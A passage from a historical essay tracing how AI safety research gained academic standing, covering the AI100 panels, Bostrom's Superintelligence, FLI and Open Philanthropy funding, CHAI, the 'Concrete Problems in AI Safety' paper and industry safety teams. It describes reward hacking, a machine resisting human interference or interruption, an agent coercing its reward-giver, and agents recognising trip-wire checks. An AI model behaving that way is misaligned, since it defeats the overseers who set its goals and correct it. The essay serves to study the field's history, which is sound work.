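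Littman, who had dismissed the alarming headlines about the open letter, chaired the next panel, which reported in September 2021. His panel took the dangers of AI more seriously than the 2016 panel had, but the dangers it called most pressing were already visible: excessive faith in technical solutions, statistical approaches to justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. Even so, Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, told the Max Planck Society in an interview that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential of rapid AI development. The German press service hpd carried the interview as *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026).

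AI100 came closer to Russell's position only in November 2026. Its third panel had 12 members, including Norvig, and was chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the panel's main conclusions that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". By then most conference authors had wanted more safety research for at least seven years, and the main conferences had published some two thousand papers on it. AI100's panels followed rather than led academic opinion on the control of capable machines.

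AAAI and AI100 may explain more of the acceptance of AI safety in its wider sense. They gave researchers a reputable way to say that AI systems could do harm and that preventing it was part of their job. This fits the strong support for safety research in the 2019 survey, which defined such research mainly as work on robust and trustworthy systems. It fits less well with the growing share of respondents who thought Russell's problem was important, although some may have understood the problem the way Dietterich and Horvitz did, as machines taking orders too literally.

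### Bostrom's book and the institutes behind it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been arguing for much more than this since the early 2000s. In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI to build safe advanced AI, and only later turned to preventing its dangers. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. In his best-known example, from 2003, a superintelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and stops people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

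Asking for only a million paperclips does not remove the danger, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly and so has reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting them. Bostrom also argued that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so people cannot rely on a machine to acquire better goals as it becomes more capable. He brought these arguments together in *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014.

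Superintelligence arguably caused both the publicity of 2014 and the agenda. Bill Gates and Musk praised the book, Bostrom spoke at the Puerto Rico conference six months after it was published, and Musk paid for the grants that followed. Dewey, one of the three people who wrote the research priorities document, worked at Bostrom's institute. If so, the agenda was the means by which a philosopher's book reached computer scientists.

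*Superintelligence* did not start Russell's campaign. He had been asking what would happen if AI succeeded since the mid-1990s. He held his Beijing panel eleven months before the book came out, and published his article with Hawking in the spring of 2014, also before the book. The book may still have made FLI's conference larger and better funded. Bostrom's earlier work could also have influenced Russell, and FHI wrote about the Beijing panel at the time. Russell in turn supported the book with an endorsement that its publisher used to promote it. Dewey's part in the research priorities shows at least that the agenda came partly from outside academic computer science.

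Another reply is that computer scientists often dismissed the book as philosophy. Dietterich and Horvitz cite it when they observe that prominent people, "mostly from outside of computer science", were worried about human survival. The machine learning researchers Gates and Burns studied in 2022 disliked philosophical approaches in general. But there is no survey of what computer scientists thought of *Superintelligence* when it appeared, and some who dismissed it had probably not read it.

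Part of the resistance may have come from the premise that a sudden jump in capability would produce a machine able to dominate the world. Burden and colleagues summarise the case for existential risk, up to and including *Superintelligence*, as beginning with this premise. The AAAI panel had doubted it in 2009, and Dietterich and Horvitz objected to it on technical grounds in 2015. Russell's argument does not need the jump, since a machine with the wrong objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, however gradually that happens. He could therefore put the problem to sceptical colleagues without first persuading them that an intelligence explosion was likely. Burden and colleagues report that later researchers also found the jump unnecessary to the case for existential risk, so Bostrom's readers might have dropped it eventually without Russell's help.

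*Superintelligence* could still affect universities through people outside computer science, such as donors and future students, while Russell's advocacy was better suited to persuading professors. Where a gain in acceptance required both the book and his advocacy, the but-for test credits the full gain to each and so counts it twice.

### How one history of the field assigns the credit

Burden and colleagues give Superintelligence a large share of the credit. They date the modern era of research on existential safety from shortly after its publication, and write that the attention the book and deep learning attracted "served as a rallying cry for research talent and funding". They conclude that progress has exploded "due in no small part" to the two together. Their main text does not mention Russell, the open letter or CHAI, and none of the four research directions it describes is the assistance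 game. The omission is surprising because the text appears in a book edited by researchers at CSER, which helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

The chapter is evidence against the agenda's importance, but not strong evidence, because Burden and colleagues wrote a history of ideas about existential risk, and the letter was deliberately written to avoid asserting that such a risk existed. The chapter also relies mainly on the order of events. The letter followed the book by only six months, so growth that began soon after the book also began soon after the letter. In one passage Burden and colleagues are more cautious, writing only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding.

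They were also explaining how the field gained people and money, not how it gained standing among other academics. If a student became worried after reading Bostrom and then found a willing supervisor because of Russell, their history would credit the book. Without Russell's campaign, AAAI's leaders would probably still have made robustness and ethics respectable, and Bostrom's readers would still have worked on superintelligence, many of them outside universities. Dietterich was best placed to bring the two groups together, since he took part in the AAAI panel, the Puerto Rico conference and the letter. But he regarded loss of control as a minor risk and probably would not have spent years campaigning about it.

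## The contribution of philanthropic money

In 2014 Dietterich expected grants to draw more academics into safety research. Donors began offering such grants in January 2015, within days of the open letter. The money and the beneficial AI agenda therefore reached universities at about the same time, and professors may have responded mainly to the money.

Money affects some measures of acceptance more directly than others. A donor can pay for academic posts, students and the writing of papers. But reviewers decide whether to publish those papers, and researchers form their own opinion of Russell's problem, although they may view a subject more favourably if it brings in grants.

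### The 2015 grants programme

On 15 January 2015, CSER announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would run the programme and take applications from anywhere in the world. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes Musk giving the open letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Russell had drafted the letter, so on Musk's account the agenda partly caused the donation, which makes the money a mediating cause.

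That account comes from FLI, which had organised the letter. Musk had praised Bostrom's book, warned about AI and become an adviser to CSER before the letter existed, so he would probably have given money to somebody without it. The letter may have had more influence on who received the money. Without the signatures of well-known computer scientists, a donor worried by Bostrom's arguments might have funded Bostrom's institute or MIRI, and universities would have received little.

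FLI offered about $6 million in the first round and published the research priorities document with its call for proposals, so applicants were responding to a description of the field that Russell had helped write. Nearly 300 applied. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff read proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and decided that there were more good proposals than FLI could fund, so they added $1,186,000. The extra money also made it easier to fund short projects, since FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years.

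FLI chose 37 projects and announced in July that it planned to give them about $7 million. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later record, lists $6.5 million in awards. The recipients included the president of AAAI, one of its past presidents, and IJCAI president Francesca Rossi.

| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon, past president of AAAI | AI systems that explain their decisions to people |
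| Tom Dietterich, Oregon State, president of AAAI | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Reasoning about probabilities with guaranteed accuracy |
| Vincent Conitzer | Systems that make moral judgements |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Learning what people value |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Simple models of highly capable AI and its safety problems |
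| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A policy research centre, for $1.5 million |

Bostrom's centre received about a fifth of the money. Russell, Fallenstein, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano had projects on giving machines the right goals or keeping them under human control. Many of the other grantees worked on robustness, explainability, law, jobs or weapons, so the programme did more for AI safety in the broad sense than for the narrower work on goals and control.

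### What the grants changed

When it announced its contribution, Open Philanthropy thought that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but it was far from clear that most would. About eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed them again, and its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, picked out four that seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. He also thought that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects might have gone ahead anyway, and that eight recipients from the effective altruism community might have done similar work without the programme. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had examined the projects in depth.

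About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money. The programme would have gone ahead anyway, so Open Philanthropy concluded that its money had added only a little to the legitimacy of the field. This modest verdict is easier to believe because Dewey had helped to run the programme and to write the research priorities document, and so had good reason to think well of the results.

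The grants were also small. Many lasted three years and averaged around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. FLI credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that recipients had organised or attended. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried about academics who relabelled their existing work as safety research without changing it. Small grants may encourage this, because a professor who cannot afford to hire anyone has little choice but to fit the grant to work already under way.

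Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums partly explained both the withdrawals and the under-representation of deep learning. According to Krueger, deep learning researchers were also the ones who dismissed Russell. In 2015, then, neither the money nor Russell's reputation had much influence on the people who were coming to dominate NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences from which the 2016 and 2022 surveys drew their respondents.

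One of the grants did reach them, by supporting a workshop that Steinhardt ran at ICML in 2016. This was probably the workshop that Krueger associates with the subject's new legitimacy. If so, a small grant for a meeting did more for acceptance than many of the research projects. The agenda would deserve some of the credit, because Musk said he had given the money in response to the letter.

The letter also influenced government funding without any help from donors. A programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including wording like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell could influence government funders more than it had thought. Here Russell's standing helped direct money to the subject, rather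 than donors' money drawing professors to it.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives three main reasons for the grant: a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, it would give those already committed more time for the work, and a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

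So one of the donor's aims was academic acceptance itself, which is why it chose Russell. He seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic the donor knew of, and he had a good reputation throughout the field.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would need other money, or to spend the grant faster, to reach $2 million.

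The forecast probably came true. CHAI's budget for 2019 was around $3 million, which suggests that it was spending close to $2 million or more by August 2018. The evidence on reputation is second-hand. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, says that CHAI's professors have an excellent reputation and that the centre can give a controversial subject academic legitimacy. But Founders Pledge relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's staff for its research, so its opinion is not independent. The reputation condition was also easy to meet, since one favourable adviser was enough.

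Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to keep funding CHAI. It added $200,000 for students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also lists $250,000 in January 2019 for engineers to work with CHAI. The largest later grant was a five-year renewal of $11,955,246, listed under 2021 in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, by June 2022 CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, about 95% of the total listed there, and about $900,000 from two other funders with an interest in existential risk.

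The money funded a good deal of activity at CHAI. Russell (2020) reports in *Progress Report* that after four years CHAI had nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students. Its annual workshop had grown from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. Berkeley's admissions committee for AI had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. Russell also believed that CHAI's papers had helped to make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI. He was in a good position to know, but he was also accounting for how CHAI had used several years of donations.

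### Whether the money or Russell mattered more

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this was already committed or soon would be. He had applied to NSF for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was intense and a decision was months away. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide a large sum soon.

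On this evidence, CHAI needed both the philanthropic money and Russell. There would have been no centre in 2016 without the money, and the donor would have had no comparable person to fund without Russell. Under the but-for test, each therefore gets full credit for CHAI, but under the Shapley value each gets half.

But Russell did not need the money for everything he did. He and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist, taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI in the spring of 2016. One of the students was Jaime Fisac, who went on to work on assistance games. The first paper on assistance games appeared in June. The course and the paper both came before Open Philanthropy's grant, but after FLI's. Without CHAI, Russell would still have had his argument, his textbook, his public platform and a few students, but far fewer people to develop the ideas and take them to other universities.

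Without Russell, Open Philanthropy would still have had $5.5 million to spend. It eventually found many other researchers to fund, and by then it could have supported AI safety in universities without him. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and his group there received $2,587,634 for computing. Dragan's laboratory received $775,000. In a separate round for work on deep learning systems, Open Philanthropy gave $15,700,072 to 23 researchers, nearly all of them at universities. They include Surya Ganguli and Chelsea Finn at Stanford, Roger Grosse at Toronto, Sam Bowman at New York University and Dan Klein at Berkeley.

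Few of the recipients could have taken Russell's place in 2016. Steinhardt and Krueger were still students. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also received money in the deep learning round, was Russell's doctoral student. Dragan had only recently become a professor, and she and Michael Wellman of Michigan were already part of the plan for CHAI. Klein and some of the others were well established, but Open Philanthropy had looked for a senior academic focused on these risks and found nobody to match Russell.

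The senior recipients of FLI's safety grants are more plausible substitutes. Dietterich and Veloso had both led AAAI, and either could have run a respected centre. But Dietterich thought loss of control was a minor risk, and Veloso's project was about explanation, so their centres would probably have studied how to make AI systems robust or understandable. That would have helped AI safety in the broad sense but done little to help control very capable machines.

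Open Philanthropy could also have divided the money among younger researchers. The sum it gave CHAI would have paid for about 18 projects of the size that FLI funded, for the same five years, and these might have produced as much research. But doctoral students need a supervisor with a permanent post, and the young researchers who cared most about the subject did not yet have such posts. Universities would most likely have taken up the control problem a few years later, once people like Steinhardt had become professors. Some of these researchers might have found it harder to get those posts without a senior ally.

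### A research community outside the universities

Most of the donors' money did not go to people like Russell. In a study reported on by Crooked Timber, Ahmed and co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into a single community, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They trace its growth through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Large gifts helped it spread. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, funded many of its organisations and projects, and the community survived his company's bankruptcy that year. Its members work in companies and policy organisations as well as universities, so its growth alone does not show that academics accepted AI safety.

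Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the AI safety community cut itself off from academia. Its members could train, find money and publish their work without submitting it to a conference. Krueger, by now a professor at Montreal, had asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues. Some replied that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, and others that they did not know how to write such papers. Language researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also funds the AI safety community, so Transformer had no obvious motive to exaggerate the community's faults.

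If this criticism is right, much of the money did little for academic acceptance and may have delayed it. A good paper that appears only on LessWrong gives a sceptical professor no reason to think better of the field. The criticism would also make Russell's part more important. He wanted his model of AI to become normal in mainstream research and not remain within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences. Another recipient of the same $5.5 million might well have put the results on a forum.

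Universities have since begun spending their own money on the subject. MIT and Princeton hired two of CHAI's former students as professors in 2021 (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). Appointing a professor may commit a university to decades of salary, whereas Berkeley only had to house a centre that donors paid for. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia had no shortage of students. By 2025 the main conferences were accepting more than a thousand safety papers a year, and their reviewers had no stake in what the donors wanted.

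This independence is only partial. Many of the professors who now work on AI safety have taken grants from Coefficient Giving, and some may have changed their research subject to get them. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Saphra and a colleague explained the rush into one kind of interpretability research: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

### How much money there was, and when

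Philanthropic funding was small when opinion changed and large when the number of papers rose. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several estimates, including about $9 million for all spending on AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million for the effective altruism movement's spending on it in 2019. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has given over $205 million since January 2024 to non-profit groups, universities and individual researchers working on the transition to very powerful AI. These figures cover different things, and the last covers more than a year, but those differences are too small to explain the growth.

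Government funding had not replaced private donations. Transformer found that American federal agencies still had little interest in alignment research, which is why most organisations in the field depended on philanthropy. The call for proposals that Russell influenced after 2015 had not led to public funding close to the scale of private funding.

The large donations of recent years could help explain why safety papers multiplied in 2024 and 2025. Their effect is hard to separate from that of language models, which arrived at about the same time and probably led donors to give more. The donations cannot explain the earlier change in academic opinion, most of which had probably happened by the end of 2019. In 2017 the whole field spent only a little more than the $7 million a year that Russell hoped CHAI alone would eventually spend. There was too little money in those years to change what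 most academics worked on, so if it helped change their minds, it probably did so through a few conspicuous grants to people they already respected.

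## The 2016 concrete-problems paper and the industry safety teams

One of the 2015 grants supported Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, while he helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." A co-founder of the AI company Anthropic later remembered it as the first mainstream paper on AI safety. Machine learning researchers may have accepted the subject once work like this gave them experiments to run, an explanation that depends on neither Russell's standing nor the donors' money.

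Their attitudes shortly before the paper appeared are consistent with this. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who also ran Open Philanthropy, had spoken with 25 AI researchers, most of them professors or senior people at private laboratories. He looked for sceptics but met fewer strong ones than he expected, although a few prominent researchers he suspected were sceptical declined to talk. The 25 mostly tolerated the subject of risks from advanced AI, but most had spent little time thinking about it, and Karnofsky thought their field gave them little incentive to do so.

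### Five problems for machine learning researchers

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems as ready for experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, wrote it with Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI, a research company that had started six months earlier. Most of them worked in the part of the field where, according to Krueger, researchers dismissed Russell as old-fashioned.

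"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it. Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while it is still learning, or because its training did not prepare it for a new situation. Amodei and colleagues illustrate these problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

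| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | An experiment they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Move a block past randomly placed vases, with no instruction to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Let an agent distort its own perception, and see whether it still does the real task |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object | Learn a task while seeing the score in only 10% of attempts |
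| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with dangers that a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent is confusing it |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and reviews a good deal of earlier work on distributional shift. There was much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, which are closest to Russell's concern. Grouping all five as AI safety problems implied that researchers who already worked on robustness were working on AI safety. This helped the field grow, and also supports the sceptic's complaint that much of the growth was relabelling.

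*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. It cites critics who had found discussion of such scenarios imprecise. Google's announcement, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" without saying whose. The description fits Bostrom's book better than the open letter, whose signatories had asked only for systems that do what people want. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had a more practical doubt about how much safety research anyone could do yet.

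### Reward hacking in Russell's terms and in the paper's

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means earning a high score, or reward, without doing what the designer wanted. Russell attributes this to people giving a capable machine a fixed objective that leaves something out. In an assistance game, the reward is only evidence about what a person wants, so the machine gains nothing by tampering with it, just as holding a match to a thermometer doesn't help someone learn the temperature.

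The assistance game is an elegant answer, but it is demanding for a working researcher, who has to give up the usual way of building a learning system and then solve a game in which one player's goal is hidden. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions it as one possible approach to side effects, and says that practical systems with a rich enough model of people are "still a long way away".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" divides reward hacking into six ordinary causes. One is that the machine sees only part of its surroundings, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more and reward it for using bleach, and the robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. The paper also gives real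 cases, including an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a circuit that would keep time but produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

Amodei and colleagues then list ten partial remedies. A designer can cap the reward, combine several rewards so that a single trick does not raise them all, or plant a weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it. None of these solves the whole problem, and they point out that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire. But a doctoral student could take a standard learning program, add one of the remedies, and measure whether the agent still did the real task. The student would not need an opinion about superintelligence, and other groups could try to beat the result.

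"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still includes the danger Russell described, but in quieter language. Amodei and colleagues write that if a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Their description of side effects, in which a machine causes major disruption for a tiny gain, is also very close to Russell's 2014 comment, but they do not credit him with this point. For earlier discussion, they cite a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, FHI.

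### How much the paper changed

Amodei described the paper's reception two months later in an interview that FLI published as Conn's *Transcript* (2016). He said AI researchers had responded extremely positively, even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worry about long-term risk, who had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought such critics had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper made the problem concrete enough for a researcher to "sit down and write a paper on it". Since he had joined OpenAI that summer, several people had told him they wanted to work on these topics.

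Amodei was judging his own paper, but Conn's experience that summer makes his account easier to believe. She had watched four White House symposia on AI, where researchers often insisted that nobody should discuss long-term concerns. Yet many of the same researchers brought up control, transparency and bias when they described their own work, so they were willing to discuss how machines could go wrong as long as nobody tied the problem to superintelligence.

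The timing also fits the paper better than the open letter. The 2016 survey of conference authors was nearly over when the paper appeared on 21 June. The letter was then 17 months old, so any quick effect it had should already have shown up in the survey results. But most of the rise in support for safety research came later, when the paper was in circulation and the industry teams were growing. The dates don't rule out a slower effect of the agenda, though, because CHAI opened in August 2016 and a new centre or a change in reputation can take years to affect opinion.

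The paper is a weaker explanation for the surge in publications. If researchers had lacked only experiments to run, safety papers should have become common at the main conferences within two or three years, but they were still rare in Silva's narrow count for 2020. That count understates the paper's influence because it leaves out most work on robustness and distributional shift in narrow systems, which the paper had encouraged. Even so, few researchers had taken up the newer problems four years after the paper came out.

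Later writers treated the paper as a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and organises its discussion of safety around the five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's problems and its cleaning robot to explain AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the definitions against real cases and looks for aspects of the failures that the definitions miss. Academics usually examine a paper this closely only when their colleagues rely on it.

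Schulman and Steinhardt helped to write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It lists four areas: making models robust, monitoring them, aligning them with human values that are hard to specify, and using machine learning against outside hazards such as cyberattacks. It states an interest in rare and long-term dangers more openly than the 2016 paper did. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, explained in the Alignment Newsletter that instead of trying to persuade machine learning researchers with philosophical arguments about alignment, he would try "winning them over with interesting problems" and making safety work a source of prestige. This shows that an organiser of the field believed researchers are persuaded this way, but it does not prove that he was right.

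### Safety teams at three companies

DeepMind's interest in safety predates Russell's campaign. Shane Legg, a co-founder, had written a doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. By 2016 DeepMind had a small technical safety group under Legg. One member, Laurent Orseau, wrote a paper with Armstrong on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist interruption. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, presented that paper and *Concrete Problems* as parts of one trend. Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, joined DeepMind's group later that year.

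Amodei led OpenAI's safety work from 2016, and Christiano joined him there. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela, Olah and others. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* that the founders did not feel OpenAI's leadership took their concerns seriously. Most of Anthropic's early employees had worked together before, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* the founders list *Concrete Problems* among their shared projects. Jan Leike, previously at DeepMind, took over alignment research at OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI gave him and Ilya Sutskever a larger team in 2023 and dissolved it the following year.

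The best-known method to come from these teams dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues trained machines on goals that nobody had written down. A person watched two short clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict rewards that would explain the choices, using this formula:

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

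Here R is the total reward that the network predicts for a clip. If the two clips have the same total, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. The machine then used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward, while the person kept comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

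This was work on scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that a model could learn to predict the reward from a small number of human judgements. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in making chatbots, although developers now also rely on AI judges and automatic checks. It gave academics a safety method to study, criticise and improve, which companies also needed for commercial reasons.

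The teams also gave academics environments for testing their ideas. OpenAI was already adding some of the five problems to Gym, its free collection of reinforcement learning environments. In 2017 DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very small grid worlds for testing agents. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. The visible reward is for reaching the goal quickly, but a hidden score also penalises the irreversible push, so researchers can measure the difference between doing well and behaving safely. DeepMind tried two standard learning methods on the set, and neither behaved safely throughout.

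Jobs in AI safety may have mattered as much as methods. In 2014 a student who wanted to work on AI safety had few possible employers besides small institutes like MIRI. By 2017 two of the most admired laboratories in machine learning were employing safety researchers. When Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, it expected close involvement with such a laboratory to give safety work more legitimacy and better career prospects. Per year, this was about nine times its first grant to CHAI. The comparison exaggerates the difference in support for safety, because most of OpenAI's work was then on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy was also paying largely for influence, and Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board.

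These jobs gave students a reason to choose the subject and professors a reason to teach it, but they also drew away people who might have become professors. University researchers still gained co-authors in the companies. Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems* with people at Google and OpenAI while he was a student, and he later supervised his own students at Berkeley.

### Links to the 2015 effort

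If the agenda helped to produce the paper and the teams, it deserves part of the credit for what they achieved. Several people connect it to both. The list of participants at the Puerto Rico conference includes Russell and two of the paper's authors, Christiano and Steinhardt. It also includes Legg, Orseau, Krakovna and Sutskever, four of the nine people whom Amodei and colleagues thank for detailed comments on their draft. They do not name Russell among the nine, but they thank his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell for discussions.

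Christiano's grant is a clearer link, because it came from the programme that Musk funded after reading the open letter. But Christiano was one of the paper's six authors, and Amodei and Olah share the main credit. Christiano had also worked on AI safety before the grant, including on a 2013 paper with Yudkowsky. Dewey later guessed that recipients from the effective altruism community might have done similar work without the programme. Christiano, who blogged about AI and philanthropy, is a likely example.

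Amodei was also connected to the 2015 effort as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He helped review the first round of proposals to FLI's programme, so he saw what safety research academics proposed when offered funding. He told Seth Baum, a risk researcher who interviewed him for FLI, that he decided to write the paper after finding the existing work scattered across unrelated parts of the literature. Reading the proposals may have helped him see this, but he did not mention them. He traced his interest to speech recognisers that failed on unfamiliar accents and to a Google photo program that had labelled Black people as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and found them thought-provoking but too far from systems he could test.

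This is fairly good evidence against a large influence from Russell. FLI had organised the open letter and was publishing the interview, so Amodei could easily have credited the 2015 effort. Russell's name came up only when Baum quoted his remark that civil engineers have no special term for building bridges that stay up. However, people do not always know what influenced them, and Amodei wanted to stress that the paper came from practical experience.

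The paper's references give a similar impression. Four of the 170 belong to the agenda: the open letter, the research priorities document, the first paper on assistance games and a related paper on the off switch. Amodei and colleagues also cite Russell and Ng's 2000 algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. They cite the letter and the priorities document near the end, in a paragraph on other calls for safety research, and note that the document treats accidents more briefly than they do. They cite nine works from FHI and MIRI in a single paragraph. They name informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano as their inspiration. Steinhardt's piece dates from June 2015, five months after he attended the Puerto Rico conference, so the conference may have influenced the paper through him. But he was already advising GiveWell on AI risk before the conference.

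*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from people who were closer to Open Philanthropy than to Russell. Karnofsky (2016), in a post of the same title, described four of them as friends and technical advisers of the organisation. By March 2017, Amodei and Christiano shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These people talked about AI risk regularly and did not need an open letter to introduce them to it. Open Philanthropy had consulted Russell in 2014, so some of his thinking may have reached them indirectly.

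The agenda contributed even less to the industry teams. DeepMind's three founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, so they contributed to the 2015 effort before they could have gained anything from it. MIRI published on shutdown in 2015, and DeepMind and FHI did so in 2016, so Russell's group was not alone in working on the off switch. OpenAI is linked to the agenda through Musk, who by 2016 had moved much of his attention and money there from FLI's programme, but he was worried about AI before the letter. The clearest later connection is Anca Dragan, who had helped Russell to start CHAI and took charge of AI safety at Google DeepMind in 2024, but by then the company had been doing safety research for at least eight years.

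The 2017 method also differs from an assistance game. Like Russell's machine, it learns what people want from their choices, but its network produces a single estimate of the reward, which the machine then tries to maximize. The machine has no lasting uncertainty about what people want, so it lacks the reason to defer to them that Russell's argument depends on. Russell could fairly describe the method as the standard model with a learned objective.

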